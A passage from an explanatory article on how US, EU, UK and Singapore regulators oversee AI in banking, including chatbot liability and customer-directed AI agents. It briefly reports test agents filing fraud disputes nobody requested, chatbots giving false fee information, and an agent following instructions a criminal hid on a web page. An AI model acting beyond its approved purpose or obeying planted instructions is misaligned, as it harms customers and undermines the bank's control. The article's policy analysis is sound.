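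Under the framework, examiners may treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. The test agents that filed fraud disputes nobody had requested failed in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document in advance what a system is for, what data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The OCC suggests monitoring rare events as well as average performance, since an agent that is right 99% of the time may still do serious damage in the other 1%.

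Another part of the framework covers systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing. An outage is obvious, but a bank might not notice for days that a working agent is waiving the wrong fees. The OCC suggests rate limits, restricted permissions, automatic cut-offs, "kill switches" and tested fallback procedures, all of which address over-reliance by the bank as a whole.

The OCC also holds that a bank that outsources an AI system generally remains accountable for the risks of using it. This applies even when the system is part of another product, such as a customer-service tool that a software company has built on another company's model. Another commentary in the National Law Review notes that a supplier may add AI to an existing product without the bank recognizing the new risk. The framework therefore encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of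 such changes.

None of this creates a new legal duty, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Since 2 November, two days before the framework came out, its examiners have also had to meet stricter conditions before making a formal criticism, called a "matter requiring attention". They must find an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Crowell & Moring note that a possible future violation isn't enough.

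Suppose an examiner finds that reviewers spend ten seconds on each freeze but can't yet show that the bank has broken any law. The examiner can raise the concern but may struggle to make it a formal criticism, because most of the financial harm falls on customers. This is an inference, and it will only become clear whether the conditions for formal criticism are as restrictive as they look once examiners apply them.

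Supervisors are already asking many of the right questions informally. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes American regulators asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how to shut the systems down. The regulators were still gathering information in October and hadn't told banks what to do. State supervisors issued their own framework in September.

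### The European Union

European law gives individuals a more direct right to a human decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the customer explicitly consents. When a bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, so a person often becomes involved only after the automated decision.

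One declined payment for a bicycle probably isn't significant enough to count. A freeze on an account that receives someone's wages very likely is.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human step. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier's fraud score if a bank's employees freeze nearly every account that scores above a certain level, but the judgment concerned credit and its application to fraud is untested.

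The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has more detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

The EU AI Act classifies software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but expressly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud from that category. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

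| Use | AI Act oversight duties | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if the score largely decides the outcome |
| Fraud system that freezes a person's account | No | Probably, if no person really decides |
| Chatbot that answers questions | No, but it has to disclose that it is AI | Rarely |
| Fraud system that blocks a company's payment | No | No, because the GDPR protects individuals |

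The AI Act therefore sets no specific oversight duty for fraud detection, ordinary customer chatbots or the screening of companies' payments. One reason for excluding fraud detection is that banks have to act within seconds and criminals could exploit delays. But that argument is much stronger for a card payment than for a two-week freeze.

EU money-laundering law will close part of this gap. From July 2027, banks that use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer will need meaningful human intervention in the decision. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. This should help a small company whose bank wants to close its account after a false match, although it won't cover every held payment.

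Lawmakers and supervisors pay more attention to bank-wide dependence. EU rules on digital resilience require banks to have plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. According to the Khaleej Times, supervisors were also asking euro-area banks to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them safely. Some firms still had significant gaps.

### The United Kingdom

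The UK had the same rule as the EU's Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Companies can now make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement. A reviewer who confirms every freeze within seconds might not meet that standard, in which case the customer would still have these rights.

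The FCA's Consumer Duty applies whether or not a member of staff is involved. Since 2023, it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and provide support that meets their needs. A bank that hides the button for reaching a person could breach the duty even if every answer its chatbot gives is correct. The duty doesn't specify how many calls a bank should answer or how quickly, so the FCA would have to judge each case.

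In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach that it believed could expose customers to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to understand about the systems they are responsible for. The regulators replied in April.

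The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October, cover at least part of the first subject. It is unclear whether the FCA regards them as the guidance the committee requested. A bank that reads about a chatbot with a list of signs of vulnerability still has to decide how many vulnerable customers its own chatbot may miss.

### Singapore's more explicit approach

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would apply to every kind of AI, including generative AI and agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The reliance rating would take account of the system's autonomy and how much humans are involved, so a bank would have to consider over-reliance directly. The inventory alone would be a large job for DBS,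 which has more than 2,000 models.

These guidelines wouldn't be legally binding either, and a bank wouldn't be fined for breaking them. But Singapore's authority can consider a bank's compliance with guidelines when it assesses the bank's overall risk, whereas the American agencies have ruled out criticising a bank for ignoring their April guidance. Banks in Singapore therefore have more reason to comply than American banks do.

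### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong?

The usual precedent is a small Canadian case about an air ticket. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

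In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was less accurate than another. The tribunal found that the airline had negligently misinformed him and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

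The reasoning applies easily to a bank. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that card payments abroad are free. The customer relies on the answer instead of using another card and spends $2,000 on a trip, and the bank charges 3%, or $60. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, in Canada or abroad. Air Canada also failed to produce the relevant contract terms, and a bank that produced clear terms might have a better defence.

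Few people would sue over $60, but if the chatbot gave the same answer to 10,000 customers who each lost that amount, the bank would gain $600,000. A supervisor can deal with this better than a series of small claims can. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the OCC's November framework treats false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies as a consumer compliance risk. The OCC suggests that banks restrict what a chatbot may state by itself and check answers that could have serious effects. After a failure, the bank may need to find everyone affected, work out what each person lost and have someone independent verify that it has put things right.

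The bank can do this only if it has kept records of the conversations, because a chatbot may have told one customer that the fee was zero and the next that it was 3%. With a fixed web page, the bank can look up what every visitor saw on a given day.

### When customers bring their own agents

Some customers now give AI agents from other companies access to their accounts to pay bills or move savings. These customers may be over-relying on an automated system, but the bank has to deal with the resulting payments.

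Banks responded quickly in October 2026, after Meta launched its assistant Muse. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and the brokerage Charles Schwab refused to let outside AI agents log in with customers' passwords. Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by such agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's own risk, and its terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised.

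Ally Bank then emailed customers in November to warn that an AI service could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Citi put a similar warning on its website and app. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors there was "a liability transfer". That article dates the bank's new terms to 27 October, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027.

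The banks have good security reasons for this. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems and leaves no separate record of what it did. A fraud model may also misclassify an account that suddenly behaves like a program. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) adds that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer had authorised.

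Banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a customer's spare cash every night from a current account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost American banks $47 billion a year. Banks may be right about the security risk, but they would have a reason to block these agents even if the agents were safe.

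TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi treats its own AI tools differently, and customers who use them face no extra liability if something goes wrong. That seems fair, because Citi chose and tested them, but it gives Citi's tools an advantage over competitors' tools.

The new terms may not settle who bears the loss if a customer asks an agent to pay a $140 electricity bill and it pays $1,400. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means of access and that person then exceeded their instructions. For example, if a woman lends her nephew her card to withdraw $40 and he takes $400, she usually bears the loss unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting his transactions. Banks want the same rule to apply when a customer gives an agent access.

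That comparison has some merit, but an agent isn't obviously a "person" in the rule's intended sense. The comparison is also weaker if a criminal hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, because the customer never gave the criminal access. Regulation E generally treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtains access by fraud, so this customer would have a stronger claim than the one whose agent misread a bill.

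Banks can't remove these protections by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers waive them. Crowell & Moring note that giving an AI agent access to an account doesn't by itself decide whether a disputed transfer was authorised. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers expect this question to lead to litigation. A chatbot that tells customers "you gave the agent your password, so you can't dispute this" could be giving false legal information. The bank should accept the customer's report and investigate.

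A better technical arrangement would give each agent its own limited access, such as permission to pay existing bills up to $200. The bank could then identify the agent, check its limits and cut it off without blocking the customer. Banks already allow some outside services to read account data in a similar way. A federal rule to require and standardise such access never took effect, because a court blocked its enforcement and the CFPB began to reconsider it. The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026.

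### Are the existing rules enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point to the Bank of America case. The fraud filter used only a few fixed rules, so a law written for advanced AI might well not have covered it, but older duties to investigate claims and treat customers fairly did. These duties also still apply when banks replace classifiers with agents. A new rule requiring human approval of every alert could be worse than none, since a bank could comply by hiring people to approve alerts without reviewing them.

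Critics of relying on general duties can cite the same case. Regulators fined the bank 22 months after it introduced the filter. A court had stopped the filter sooner, but only after customers found lawyers. A person who has just lost access to their money would find it hard to enforce a general standard of fairness. General duties also depend on agencies willing to enforce them, and the CFPB has withdrawn guidance and ended several orders early.

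Uncertainty is also a problem for banks. The OCC tells them that using an agent to release held payments is a critical use, but not what error rate would be acceptable. A cautious bank may decide against using an agent, even if it would release honest customers' money sooner than the bank's overworked investigators do, while a less cautious bank may go ahead with little evidence.

The existing duties are probably enough to decide who was right once a customer complains and a person reviews the case. They do much less to make a bank look for mistakes that nobody reports. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires a bank to investigate a random sample of the customers it has blocked. A narrow rule could require banks to do this for account freezes, and to record how long each freeze lasted and how often freezes were reversed. The rule would apply whether the bank used three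 fixed flags, a neural network or an AI agent. The cost would be modest, since a sample of a few hundred cases is enough.
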